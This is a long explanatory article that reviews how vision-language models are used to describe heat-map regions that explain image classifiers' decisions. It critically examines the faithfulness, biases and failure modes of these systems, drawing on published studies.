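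Some systems instead pass the hottest point to a segmentation model, which outlines the object there. The region then includes the whole dog, even the body that fell below both thresholds, and excludes the snow. Depending on how the region is chosen, an accurate caption could therefore be "a pointed ear and some snow", "a pointed ear" or "a husky", though the classifier's decision would be the same each time.

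### Crops, outlines, overlays and masks

A crop shows detail but removes the surroundings. *Describe Anything* (2025), which presents a model for describing marked regions, measured the effect with a benchmark of 892 questions about what a good description should include and leave out. The model scored 48.7% with only the full image and 60.1% with only a crop. Simply joining the two lowered the score to 42.4%, while a design that lets the crop's features draw on those of the full image raised it to 67.3%. According to *One Patch to Caption Them All* (2025), crops generally work better than marks for broad regions and worse for small ones, and a crop cannot follow a concave outline. Heat-map regions can have any shape, including concave ones.

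Marking the region on the image, instead of cropping to it, keeps its surroundings visible. *What does CLIP know about a red circle?* (2023) reports that a simple red circle can work better than a crop on some tasks with models that match images and text. But when researchers outlined objects in red for *VoCap* (2025) and asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to describe them, it sometimes focused on objects in the background, so they blurred the background as well. In tests for *RESAnything* (2025), the colours of boxes and outlines also influenced the attributes that models reported, so a red outline is a poor choice when the user wants to know whether the classifier relied on something red.

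An overlay, which puts the heat map's colours on top of the picture, can show the answering model how the heat varies inside the region. It also obscures the picture's own colours, and the model has to understand what the added ones mean. In *Using LLMs to explain AI-generated art classification via Grad-CAM heatmaps*, Castellano, Miccoli and colleagues gave three VLMs overlays of artworks and asked why a classifier had focused on those areas when it sorted human art from AI-generated art. Although the prompt explained the heat map, one VLM, InstructBLIP, often mistook it for a thermal image, and in one case wrote about the temperature of the artwork's surface. InstructBLIP still scored 0.40 on the paper's automatic measure of how well the text fitted the image and the label, while LLaVA-NeXt, whose explanations the researchers found more insightful, scored 0.36.

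A mask blacks out everything outside the region. *RESAnything* tested masked views on the task of finding the object that a phrase refers to. With masked views alone, the average overlap with the correct object was 47.2%. Adding a view of the whole picture with a box around the region raised the overlap to 72.2%. With only the mask, the model usually failed to infer what the object was doing or how it related to its surroundings.

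Context tends to make descriptions more accurate, but it also lets the answering model use parts of the image that the heat map did not highlight. For example, a patch of grey fur could belong to many animals, but a model that can also see the head may describe the patch as "the flank of a husky". The user may then wrongly conclude that the patch alone was enough to identify the breed.

### Wording the question

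An open request such as "describe this region" does not suggest an answer, but the reply may leave out the detail that matters. *RESAnything* notes that models tend to oversimplify unless the prompt asks for specific attributes. A pointed question such as "Is there snow in this region?" addresses the detail directly, but someone must first suspect that snow is relevant.

Questions that begin with "why" are riskier. *SpatiaLab* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning, describes VLMs answering them with coherent stories that the picture does not support. A model might say that an object leans because the surface is slippery, or that a shelf is tilted because of an earthquake. "Why did the classifier choose 'husky'?" could produce a similar story, because the answering model has no access to the classifier's features.

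Designers also decide whether to put the predicted label in the prompt. One reason to include it is that VLMs often struggle to describe a marked region in detail but can readily expand a short label into a full description, as *Describe Anything* reports. The paper used VLMs to turn human-supplied labels into training captions, then trained its own model to work without labels. In an explanation system, however, the label comes from the classifier and may be wrong. The answering model may then describe the label instead of the picture, as Hendricks and colleagues' bird generator did.

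*Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (2026) describes a way to measure this kind of influence. The method keeps the picture and question fixed and changes only one sentence of accompanying text, which is sometimes false, so any change in the answer must come from the text. An explanation system could run a similar check with only three queries, one with the predicted label, one without it and one with a label the classifier rejected.

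### Verdicts from models that never see the picture

Tursun, Denman and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Self-Explainability of Deep Neural Networks with Heatmap Captioning and Large-Language Models*, turned heat maps into text by filling in a template. Their software thresholds a Grad-CAM map, treats each connected patch as one object and draws a box around it. It then works out four things about each box:

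- **Identity.** CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image, picks a name for the crop from the categories of COCO, a standard collection of labelled photographs.
- **Position and size.** The software records which ninth of the picture contains the centre of the box, and what share of the picture the box fills.
- **Hottest parts.** It divides the box into nine parts and lists the three with the most heat.
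- **Colours.** It takes the pixels with heat above 0.5 and names their three main colours from a list of 93.

Everything in the caption except the object's name comes from a simple calculation that a reader can check. ChatGPT then receives the caption, a note on how the heat map was made, and a question, such as whether the network is working properly.

One of their examples uses a picture of a cat and a dog, with one map for the label "tiger cat" and another for "bull mastiff". The caption for the tiger cat map describes a dog near the top that fills 13.33% of the picture, and the caption for the bull mastiff map describes a cat near the bottom that fills 23.79%. If the captions are right, the network relies on the wrong animal for each label, which would be a serious fault. The researchers asked ChatGPT whether the network could accurately classify the image as a cat or a dog. ChatGPT repeated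 both captions and concluded that the network probably could, because each map showed strong activation "on the corresponding object". It added that a firm conclusion would require more information about the network's training data, architecture and performance.

The prompt was partly to blame, because it also stated that the tiger cat map showed activation on a cat and the bull mastiff map on a dog. ChatGPT therefore had contradictory information, and it accepted the version in which nothing was wrong without mentioning the conflict. The network may have relied on the wrong animals, CLIP may have misnamed the crops, or the researchers may have pasted the captions in the wrong order. Tursun and colleagues do not comment on the mismatch, and someone who read only ChatGPT's conclusion would not have known to investigate it.

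The researchers edited the captions in the other two examples. For a picture of a go-kart and its driver, the software reported a single object, a "car" (COCO has no category for go-karts). The researchers changed this to "a go-kart with a human driver" and added a hint that the driver and the kart were equally salient. Asked about possible shortcomings, ChatGPT answered that the network might not distinguish the driver from other things. In a picture of two identical objects, CLIP labeled one a kite and the other a bird. After the researchers changed the caption so that both were birds, ChatGPT described the network as useful for locating birds. Both responses followed from the researchers' wording. The researchers disclose the edits and acknowledge that the approach needs more accurate captions.

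*BreastXAgent* (Turab, Vavekanand and Fatima, 2026) gives the language model even less information. A classifier rates breast density on mammograms, and a text-only model, Llama 3.1, writes a report. Llama receives the label, the confidence and the file name of the Grad-CAM map, but not the map or the mammogram. When it wrote reports on 160 mammograms without controls, 75% of them overstated what Grad-CAM had shown. One stated that the map "clearly shows" density in the upper outer quadrant of the breast, a location that could not have been inferred from its input.

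Strict instructions cut the rate of such overclaims to 12.5%. The full system sorts cases by the classifier's confidence and replaces any report that contains forbidden wording, such as "proves" or "biopsy", with a fixed text. Its overclaim rate was zero, but this is weak evidence because the filter removes phrases that would be counted as overclaims. Turab and colleagues acknowledge that the filter can miss overclaims in other words, and a sample report they print seems to contain one. It places the strongest activation in the "central-to-lower" part of the breast and suggests that internal tissue patterns were the main influence on the label.

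### One point becomes a whole object

Showing the answering model the actual region avoids some of these problems. *VALE* (Natarajan and Nambiar, 2024) uses SHAP to find the point in the image with the highest Shapley value. The Segment Anything Model, a general-purpose segmentation model, takes this point and proposes three outlines, each with a confidence score. VALE cuts out the region with the highest score and gives it to LLaVA, a VLM, with a prompt that asks it to explain the object in the image and ends with the predicted label.

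For a photograph of a bald eagle, LLaVA described the white head and tail and the brown body, which are good features for recognising the species. It also described the bird as flying, whereas a person who wrote a description for comparison noted that the talons seemed to be resting on something. Natarajan and Nambiar attribute the difference to the missing background, since spread wings usually mean flight.

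The larger problem is that segmentation expands a point into a whole object. If the highest value lay on the beak, LLaVA would still receive and describe the whole eagle, including the tail. The classifier contributes only one point and a label to such a description, and the segmentation model and the VLM supply the rest. The shape of the segment can also reveal what the object is, even when the classifier relied on colour or texture.

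The position of the highest point depends on the maximum number of evaluations that SHAP may use. With 100 or 200 evaluations, the point fell outside the eagle and the segment included background. With 300, 500 or 1,000, it fell on the bird. Natarajan and Nambiar treat the low settings as failures to find the right region. They may well be correct, because Shapley estimates from few evaluations are rough. But a classifier that relied on the sky would also produce a point outside the bird. Designers who adjust the setting until the point lands on the object will discard some cases where the classifier relied on the background, which are the ones users most need to see.

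*VALE* also reports a small test, on one photograph, of the label's effect. Adding "bald_eagle" to the prompt raised LLaVA's BLEU score from 0.163 to 0.267. (BLEU runs from 0 to 1 and measures how many short word sequences a text shares with a reference.) Natarajan and Nambiar concluded that the classifier's prediction directly influences the VLM's output, and they kept the label in the prompt because it improved the score. The test measured only whether the text became more like a person's description of an eagle. When the prompt includes the label, the VLM's description is no longer an independent check on that label.

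They then tried the system on their own classifier, which sorts sonar pictures into "airplane", "ship" and "seafloor" and was right about 96% of the time on test images. With the standard prompt, LLaVA described a sunken plane as apparently made of wood. They also tried a longer prompt that named the sonar technique and instructed LLaVA to ignore the background. For the plane, the new answer mostly explained that the resolution was too low for details. For a ship, the BLEU score rose from 0.057 to 0.270, and LLaVA now described a yacht. However, its description and the human reference both contain the phrase "windows and portholes aligned along the sides, indicative of a yacht design". The same wording is unlikely to have been written twice independently, so the reference may be partly based on LLaVA's output.

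*TextCAM* (2025) combines class activation maps, the family of heat maps that includes Grad-CAM, with a VLM's ability to match images and text. It aims to identify both the region and the visual attributes that most plausibly drove the decision, which is more specific than describing the whole object.

### Scoring what remains visible

Like the systems described so far, *LangXAI* (Nguyen, Clement and colleagues, 2024) produces one text per picture, which is impractical to read for thousands of pictures. It gives OpenAI's GPT-4 Vision the picture, the heat map, the predicted label and the true label, and prompts it to explain the decision and judge how reliable it is. This can help someone review a classifier's past mistakes, but a new picture usually has no true label to supply. The paper compares the texts with one expert's interpretations of five samples per task. For classification, the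 texts scored 0.93 out of 1 for similarity of meaning, but five samples are too few to support much of a conclusion.

A different team, Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Framework for Automated Explain Vision Model Using Vision-Language Models*, set out to assess classifiers over whole datasets. They also replaced the heat-map overlay with a mask, because overlay colours can hide the details that a VLM needs. Their mask has a soft edge:

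$$M_{xy} = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(\alpha(\beta - v_{xy})\big)} \qquad\qquad A_{xy} = I_{xy}\cdot M_{xy}$$

Here $v_{xy}$ is the heat at a pixel, from 0 to 1, $I_{xy}$ is the pixel's original value and $A_{xy}$ is its value in the masked picture. The threshold $\beta$ is the heat at which a pixel keeps half its brightness, and $\alpha$ sets how abruptly the picture fades to black. With $\alpha = 25$, a pixel with an original brightness of 200 ends up as follows:

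| Heat | Brightness with β = 0.4 | Brightness with β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 100 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 185 | 15 |
| 0.6 | 199 | 100 |
| 0.7 | 200 | 185 |

The VLM receives the masked picture and the predicted label. It briefly evaluates whether the visible part fits the label, explains its evaluation and gives a score from 0 to 5. A 5 means the visible part covers the entire object and nothing irrelevant, and a 2 means it covers only a small part of the object. The score therefore depends more on how much of the object is visible than on how well the visible part supports the label. A classifier that recognised a zebra from one patch of stripes would have a good reason for its label but could still get a 2.

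To test the VLMs' scores, Nguyen and colleagues collected 200 images, made Grad-CAM maps for two classifiers and scored the results themselves. They measured how closely the VLMs' scores followed their own. They also rejected any text that contained false information, did not match the predicted object or gave a score that did not fit its justification.

| VLM | Picture | Correlation with human scores | Acceptable texts |
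|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Masked | 0.54 | 85.58% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Overlay | 0.53 | 75.62% |
| Gemini-1.5-flash | Masked | 0.50 | 79.41% |
| Gemini-1.5-flash | Overlay | 0.41 | 54.22% |

The average correlation between human annotators was 0.71, so the VLMs agreed with people moderately well but clearly less than people agreed with one another. Masking improved the texts from both VLMs, and Gemini's scores improved much more than GPT-4o-mini's. Even in the best case, about one text in seven was unacceptable.

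The threshold had a larger effect than the choice of VLM. With Gemini, raising $\beta$ from 0.4 to 0.6 increased the correlation from 0.50 to 0.64. For the better result, the paper gives $\alpha$ as 25 in the text but 15 in the table. Shortening or lengthening the prompt made little difference, with correlations of 0.52 and 0.53.

Nguyen and colleagues also compared the VLMs with three older measures, which alter the picture according to the heat map and record how the classifier's output changes. The older measures' correlations with the human scores were only 0.35, 0.33 and 0.16. The researchers note that a fair comparison is difficult, because the older measures do not assess whether the classifier focused on the correct object. The VLM never runs the classifier. Like the human annotators, it judged how well the visible region matched the object, so a high correlation means that its judgments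 agreed with theirs. The older measures may have scored badly here because they measure whether the region affected the output.

For a whole dataset, the system sorts pictures into four groups by whether the label was right and whether the VLM's score was high. Pictures with a correct label and a low score are the most interesting, since they would count as successes if only accuracy were measured.

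### The red-dot test

Nguyen and colleagues tested this sorting on classifiers with a known fault. They trained 31 models to tell cats from dogs, some on ordinary pictures and the others on pictures in which the cats had a red dot at the top right. A model trained on the dotted pictures can learn to look for the dot instead of the cat. The dot is then a shortcut, meaning a cue that goes with the label in the training pictures but is not part of the object itself. For each model, the researchers ran the procedure on 20 training pictures and counted those with a wrong label or a low score.

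| Average share of pictures | Ordinary training | Red-dot training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label, high score | 71.3% | 50.5% |
| Correct label, low score | 28.7% | 47.1% |
| Wrong label, high score | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| Wrong label, low score | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The procedure flagged about 10 pictures in 20 for the models trained with the dot and about 6 in 20 for the others. The paper reports a correlation of −0.70 between the flagged share and the type of training, though the sign depends only on how the two types are coded. This result is useful because nearly all the labels were correct, so accuracy would have revealed very little.

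It is less useful to someone with only one classifier to check. Nguyen and colleagues do not report how much the two groups overlapped or propose a cut-off, and the ordinary models still had low scores on more than a quarter of their pictures. The base rate also varies with the type of network. Among general-purpose classifiers with no planted dot, the share of pictures with a correct label and a low score was 4.5% for ResNet18 and 28.5% for ConvNeXt-tiny. A share of 35% for an unfamiliar classifier could result from a shortcut or just from an architecture that produces scattered heat maps.

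The test also measured scores rather than explanations, and the reported results do not include how often the VLM's text mentioned a red dot. A user who saw a low score would therefore know to look more closely, but not necessarily what to look for. The dot's position probably helped as well, because a mask that keeps only the corner hides the cat, which makes the problem easy for the VLM to detect. If the shortcut had been a collar, the heatmap would have highlighted the cat's neck, and the visible region could have looked like reasonable evidence for "cat".

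### Several rounds of questions

Most of these systems give the user one answer. *Conversational Explanations* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces EMCEE, a version of LLaVA-1.5 that takes free-form questions about a classifier's heat map. In each of five training rounds, the model generated 2,000 conversations, a filter removed exchanges flagged as false, and the model learned from the rest.

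The filter was trained on 1,500 true and false sentences about machine learning and explanation methods, and it classified 79.5% of new ones correctly. It could catch the false claim that Grad-CAM has no limitations, but it had no information for checking claims about what a particular classifier used in a particular picture.

In a study of EMCEE and the original LLaVA-1.5, 40 people held conversations that averaged 22.8 turns. The researchers sorted the participants' 358 questions into three groups: 87 about general concepts ("What is a deep learning model?"), 168 about the explanation on the screen ("What do different colors represent in SHAP?") and 103 that went further, for example to other methods or predictions. Annotators checked ten of EMCEE's answers from each group and rated 80% to 87% of them factually correct, depending on the group, compared with 70% to 77% for the original model.

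Most of the published example questions are about how the methods work, and a language model can answer them from general knowledge. But one person asked how the classifier should label the picture if an important part of the animal were blocked. To find out what the classifier would do, someone would have to cover that part and run the classifier again, whereas EMCEE can only discuss the explanation it already has.

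Other systems do obtain new information between rounds. *Segmentation, Detection and Explanation* (2026) describes a CT scan system that, when the user asks for "a closer look", crops the object, enlarges the crop and runs the whole model on it again. This helps with fine detail, but the crop follows a reference outline of the object, so the crop does not show which part of the scan led to the first answer.

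*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) presents an agent that goes back to the classifier to test its guesses about what the classifier relies on. The agent can generate images, edit one aspect of them, such as the background, and read the classifier's score for each version. These scores can contradict the agent's first guess.

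## What an answer about a region establishes

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "snow leopard". A heat map highlights the animal's flank, and a VLM that receives a crop of the flank replies that it shows pale fur with dark rosettes. Many users would take the rosettes to be the reason for the label. That conclusion needs three premises:

1. The label depended on the pixels in the highlighted region.
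2. The answering model describes those pixels correctly.
3. The property it names, and not another property of the same pixels, raised the classifier's score.

If all three are true, the classifier chose "snow leopard" because of the rosettes. Most systems that describe highlighted regions don't check that the rosettes mattered, rather than the colour of the fur or the outline of the leg.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

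*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that researchers should judge whether an explanation is faithful (true to how the model decided) separately from whether it is plausible (convincing to people). The paper is about natural language processing (NLP), but the distinction applies equally well to images. For instance, a separate text generator trained on human explanations comes with "no faithfulness guarantee". The worst case the paper describes is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes the convincing but unfaithful explanation that comes with it.

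People cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, because they do not know how the model made its decision. Human ratings therefore measure plausibility, as do comparisons with human-written text, such as VALE's BLEU scores.

An explanation can help users make better decisions without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Even though the highlights would have nothing to do with the model's reasoning, users would make better decisions with them, because a highlighted comma looks like a bad reason for a prediction.

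In the same paper, Jacovi and Goldberg argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing, because every explanation simplifies and a critic can nearly always find a counterexample. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a particular task or type of input. For answers about regions, that means asking how often each premise holds and whether a user can tell when it fails.

### Whether the label depended on the highlighted pixels

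A heat map that explains a classifier should change when the classifier changes. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). First, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one block at a time from the output layer down, and recomputed the heat map after each step. Second, they shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a new network until it matched more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network has memorised its training pictures and does no better than chance on new ones.

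Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed in both checks. Maps from guided backpropagation, which gave nearly the same map for a cat and a dog, did not change when the weights were randomized. Neither did maps from Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the outputs of the two methods. Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, which uses no training or classifier, and its output looked strikingly similar to some of the heat maps. A VLM could describe the bird outlined in such a map quite accurately, but it would give the same description for a network that had learned nothing.

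Another method in the study, integrated gradients, multiplies gradients by pixel values. When several blocks of the classifier had random weights, the method's maps still showed the shape of a bird because the pixel values kept it visible, but the pattern of positive and negative values was unrelated to that of the original map. Looking at a heat map is therefore a poor way to tell whether the map depends on the classifier.

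Later work disputes what the checks prove about particular methods. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the results of the random-weights check depend on the data. Guided backpropagation passed the check on custom tasks where each picture contained several objects but only one determined the label. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends comparing any finding about a trained network with the same analysis of a randomised one, but calls this a low bar.

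Grad-CAM meets that standard but can still highlight pixels that the classifier cannot use. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) trained a network with some weights permanently set to zero, so that nothing in the bottom 24% of a picture could affect the output. The correct label was still among the network's top five guesses 87.0% of the time, compared with 90.4% for an unrestricted version. They then gave it pictures that each showed two animals of the same species, one in the part the network could use and the other mostly in the unused strip.

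Grad-CAM put heat on the strip, with a norm (the square root of the summed squares) about 22% of the whole map's. This happens because Grad-CAM averages each channel's gradients into a single weight. Suppose a network ignores the bottom row of a 2×2 grid, and one channel responds to leopards' faces. The picture has a face at the top left and another at the bottom left. If the channel's average gradient is 0.3, Grad-CAM multiplies every cell by 0.3, so the bottom-left face gets heat even though the network ignores it. A related method, HiResCAM, multiplies each cell by its own gradient, which is zero in the bottom row, so that face gets no heat.

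| Cell | Channel | Gradient | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| Top right | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 4 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Grad-CAM gives both faces the same heat, although the lower one has no effect on the score. A caption of the lower face could be accurate and still describe something irrelevant to the label. In the experiment, HiResCAM put no heat on the strip, but its maps were blank over the lower 61% of the picture, much of which the network could use.

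The problem with averaging does not arise in every network. Many recent classifiers average each channel over the whole grid and then take a weighted sum. In these networks, as Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) explain in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, the gradient is the same in every cell of a channel, so averaging the gradients loses nothing. Before Grad-CAM removes negative values, the map (rescaled by a constant) satisfies

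$$\sum_{u,v} M_c(u,v) = HW\,(z_c - b_c)$$

where $M_c(u,v)$ is the heat for label $c$ in one cell, $H$ and $W$ are the height and width of the grid, $z_c$ is the logit and $b_c$ is a constant that does not depend on the picture. The map is an exact breakdown of the logit by cell. This is about the best support that the premise gets, but it applies to cells of the last layer. Each cell draws on a wide area of the picture, so the pixels directly beneath a hot cell may not be the ones that produced the heat.

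SHAP has a different weakness. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a result about every method that is both complete and linear, including SHAP. A method is complete if the values it assigns to features add up to the difference between the score for the input and the average score over a set of baseline inputs. It is linear if, whenever the score is a sum of one term per feature, the value it assigns to each feature depends only on that feature's term.

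An example with one feature shows the difficulty. Suppose the feature is the brightness of a patch, which is 0.5 in the picture, and that half the baseline pictures have brightness 0 and half have brightness 1. By completeness, the SHAP value is the score at 0.5 minus the average of the scores at 0 and 1.

| Classifier | Score at 0 | Score at 0.5 | Score at 1 | SHAP value | Effect of a small change from 0.5 |
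|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | None |
| B | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 | Score rises with brightness |
| C | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | None (flat from 0.4 to 0.6) |

A and B have the same SHAP value, but only B responds to brightness near 0.5. A and C respond identically near 0.5 but have different SHAP values. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that such pairs always exist when the possible classifiers are as flexible as ordinary neural networks. A rule that uses only a feature's SHAP value to decide whether the classifier is sensitive to small changes in that feature can do no better than random guessing. If the rule detects 80% of real dependences, it can correctly rule out at most 20% of the features that have no effect, the same as answering "yes" at random 80% of the time.

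Those percentages are for the least favourable classifiers, so the theorem rules out a general guarantee but doesn't prove that SHAP fails on every network. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested networks trained on three standard image collections. SHAP, plain gradients and LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the classifier's responses to altered inputs, were all close to random guessing. The features in these tests were single pixels, whereas a user of heat maps usually looks at a region of thousands. The theorem extends to groups of features, but neither it nor the experiments covered Grad-CAM.

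They recommend defining the question precisely and then running the classifier many times on altered inputs. They calculate that about 20,000 runs testing for sensitivity to a ten-pixel watermark would detect more than 90% of real dependences with no false alarms, provided the score cannot change too abruptly.

Choosing a heat-map method also remains a problem in practice. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that no such method is free of assumptions. They cite a study of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

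### Whether the description is correct

Models that answer questions about pictures have long tended to give the most common answer. In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) found that "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions in the original VQA dataset that began "What sport is". People had written the questions while looking at the pictures, so they tended to ask about things that were there. A program that answered "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" would have scored 87% on those questions without using the picture.

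To build the balanced second version of the dataset, Goyal and colleagues showed workers a question, its answer and 24 similar pictures, and asked them to pick one for which the answer would be different. The best model they tested scored 60.4% on the original questions and 54.2% on the balanced set. Training on the full balanced set raised its score on that set to 59.1%.

The habit persists in much stronger models. For *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) made 554 pairs of pictures. One picture in each pair shows a subject with the usual number of some part, and the other shows the same subject with an unusual number, such as a rabbit with four ears. Sixteen VLMs, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Sonnet 5, chose the right count for 91.6% of the ordinary pictures and 49.5% of the altered ones. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%, although they saw each picture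 for only a few seconds. When the VLMs were wrong about an altered picture, they gave the usual count 77% of the time, so poor counting does not explain most of the errors.

The models wrongly gave the usual count more often when the editing had removed a part (64% to 67% of cases) than when it had added one (22% to 36%). *Vision Language Models are Biased* cites a related experiment in which researchers removed common objects from their usual scenes, and VLMs often answered that the objects were still there. A VLM used to explain a classifier may well report a feature that the labelled object normally has but the crop does not show.

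Rewording the question does not solve the problem. When Alzahrani and colleagues replaced a word such as "parrot" with "animal", accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that recognising the parrot in the picture was enough to trigger the usual answer. Warning the models that some pictures had unusual counts raised accuracy on the altered pictures by 4.3 points, and letting four of the models reason before answering raised it by 3.8 points.

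Hiding the surroundings helps, but the gain varies between studies. Alzahrani and colleagues blurred everything except the parts to be counted and gained 4.3 points. *Vision Language Models are Biased* tested five older VLMs on other kinds of pictures, and masking out the background nearly doubled their accuracy, a gain of 21 points. A crop of the highlighted region may therefore reduce the habit, but a leg or a feather is often enough to reveal the animal. *Vision Language Models are Biased* also found that writing the subject's name on the picture lowered accuracy by a further 2 to 6 points. A predicted label in the prompt could do the same, although the "parrot" result suggests that the effect may be small once the VLM has recognised the subject.

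VLMs can also describe pictures they never received. *MIRAGE* (2026) reports that all the frontier models it tested did this at very high rates, without any sign of uncertainty, and scored well on image benchmarks without the pictures. Their written reasoning looked just like reasoning about a real picture. *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares a model's responses to the same question with and without the picture, because you can't tell from a single response whether the model used it.

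An easy control for an explanation system would be to compare the VLM's description of a crop with the description it gives from the label alone. If it answers "pale fur with dark rosettes" when given only the label "snow leopard", the same words about a crop are weak evidence of what the crop shows. They may still be true, since most snow leopards look like that.

Errors of this kind tend to make an explanation more convincing, because they replace what is in the region with what people expect to find there. Habitual answers do the most harm when a classifier uses a shortcut, because it may have relied on something unexpected. But errors in the description are the easiest for a user to catch. Anyone can compare "dark rosettes" with the crop, although checking a description of an X-ray or a tissue slide requires an expert.

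### Whether the named property mattered

Suppose the heat map and the description are both right. Two classifiers label the same photograph "elephant", and both rely on the elephant's head, but one has learned the outline of the head and trunk while the other has learned the texture of wrinkled grey skin.

Grad-CAM keeps only the total across channels for each cell. If the outline channel in the first classifier has the same values and weight as the texture channel in the second, and no other channel contributes, the two heat maps are identical, and so are the crops made from them.

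The answering model then receives the same crop, label and question in both cases, so its answers must also be the same, apart from random variation. If a user asks whether the classifier relied on shape or texture and the model answers "shape", the answer is right about one classifier and wrong about the other. Asking more questions about the crop or using a more accurate VLM does not help, because nothing in the input distinguishes the two classifiers.

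The two classifiers may make different mistakes on other pictures. The one that uses shape might label a smooth elephant-shaped balloon "elephant", while the one that uses texture might give the same label to a close-up of hide. To predict such mistakes, an auditor needs to know whether the classifier uses shape or texture.

Two real classifiers would rarely have identical heat maps. A texture classifier might spread its heat over the whole body, while a shape classifier might favour the edges. Such differences could be a useful clue, but much of this information is lost before the region reaches the answering model, because the grid is coarse, a threshold discards the variation within the region, and a segmentation model may replace the region with the whole animal. Even when the regions differ, each will usually contain both some outline and some skin.

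A VLM could also draw on general findings about which cues classifiers prefer, but its answer would then be a guess based on other classifiers. The guess might often be correct, but it would be wrong about an unusual classifier, which is the kind auditors most need to find.

The same difficulty affects tests that hide parts of a picture. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2026) point out in *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* that covering the region for "snake body" removes nearly the same pixels as covering the region for "scaly texture". If the score falls after either change, the test cannot show which property mattered. Some properties, such as the relation between two features, have no clear region to cover.

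Yamauchi and colleagues also object to choosing explanations by how well they match the image, since a good match shows only that the text describes something visible. For a photograph of a brambling, a small bird with orange markings, two earlier methods produced "birdseed" and "feeding on ground". Both fit the photograph, which had seeds in it, but they would also fit photographs of many other birds. Their own method instead measures how much the property described in the text affects the classifier's score.

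### Answers as a screen for problems

Defenders of these systems can still argue that an answer can show that something is wrong, even if it does not reveal the reason for a label. If a classifier labels a picture "husky" and the highlighted region contains only snow, the label should be checked. The red-dot test gave this claim some support, because more pictures with low scores came from classifiers trained on the dot. The crossed captions for the cat and the dog should have prompted a similar check.

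The claim is reasonable, but finding no dog in the region is much more informative than finding one. If the classifier recognised the dog, its heatmap would normally highlight some part of the dog, so a region without any dog is hard to reconcile with a good reason. A region that contains the dog is consistent with a good reason, but also with reliance on the dog's collar, a watermark over its fur or the wrong feature of its face.

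Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 pictures correctly, but 100 of those labels rest on a shortcut, and half of those shortcuts lie outside the labelled object. Suppose also that a wrong heat map or caption produces a false alarm for 10% of the other 900 pictures.

| Highlighted region | Labels based on a shortcut | Other labels | Share based on a shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not contain the object | 50 | 90 | 36% |
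| Contains the object | 50 | 810 | 6% |

A mismatch raises the chance of a shortcut from 10% to 36%, which is enough to justify an investigation, though most mismatches are still false alarms. A match lowers the chance only to 6%. If every shortcut were part of the object, as a collar is part of how a dog looks in a photograph, a match would give no reassurance and every mismatch would be a false alarm.

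Chapagai and colleagues ran a large test of a similar screen. They trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer (a network built on attention) to detect findings on chest X-rays from one American hospital. They examined 303,768 decisions by each model, on X-rays from that hospital, from Stanford and from two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the models reported were false, depending on the model and site, so a good warning sign would have been useful.

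For each decision, the researchers divided the chest's share of the heat by its share of the picture's area. An even spread of heat gives a ratio of 1. With Grad-CAM and the convolutional network, the median ratio was between 1.55 and 1.67 for both true and false findings, and fewer than 3% of all reported findings had a ratio below 1. Checking for heat on the wrong part of the picture would therefore have caught hardly any of the many false findings.

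The researchers also measured how often a true finding had a higher ratio than a false one, where 0.5 is chance. They did the same for the network's confidence, meaning how far its score lay above the threshold for reporting a finding. The figures for the convolutional network were:

| Site | Heat on the chest | Network's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| Stanford | 0.49 | 0.61 |
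| Hanoi | 0.62 | 0.69 |

Adding the ratio to a confidence-based error detector set up at the training hospital did not meaningfully improve detection for either model at any site, and in Hanoi it made the detector for the convolutional network worse. At the training hospital, findings with more concentrated heat were slightly more likely to be false after accounting for confidence, but in Hanoi they were more likely to be true. Chapagai and colleagues think much of this reversal came from a different mix of findings at each site.

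These results are evidence against using the location of the heat to find wrong labels. They are less informative about shortcuts, because a correct label reached for a bad reason counted as a success. The ratio is also less detailed than a caption, which might mention a metal marker or a chest tube inside the chest area. Chapagai and colleagues suggest testing verbal explanations in the same way, at several hospitals and against the model's own confidence. The comparison with confidence is important because confidence is available without a heat map or a VLM.

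### Questions that the picture can settle

Users can check some answers by looking at the picture and the highlighted region. Other answers are about the classifier, and to check those, users have to run it again on altered pictures.

| Question | How to check the answer |
|---|---|
| Is there snow in the highlighted region? | Look at the region |
| Does the region include any part of the dog? | Look at the region |
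| Does the description fit the fur? | Look at the region |
| Did the label depend on this region? | Alter the region and run the classifier again |
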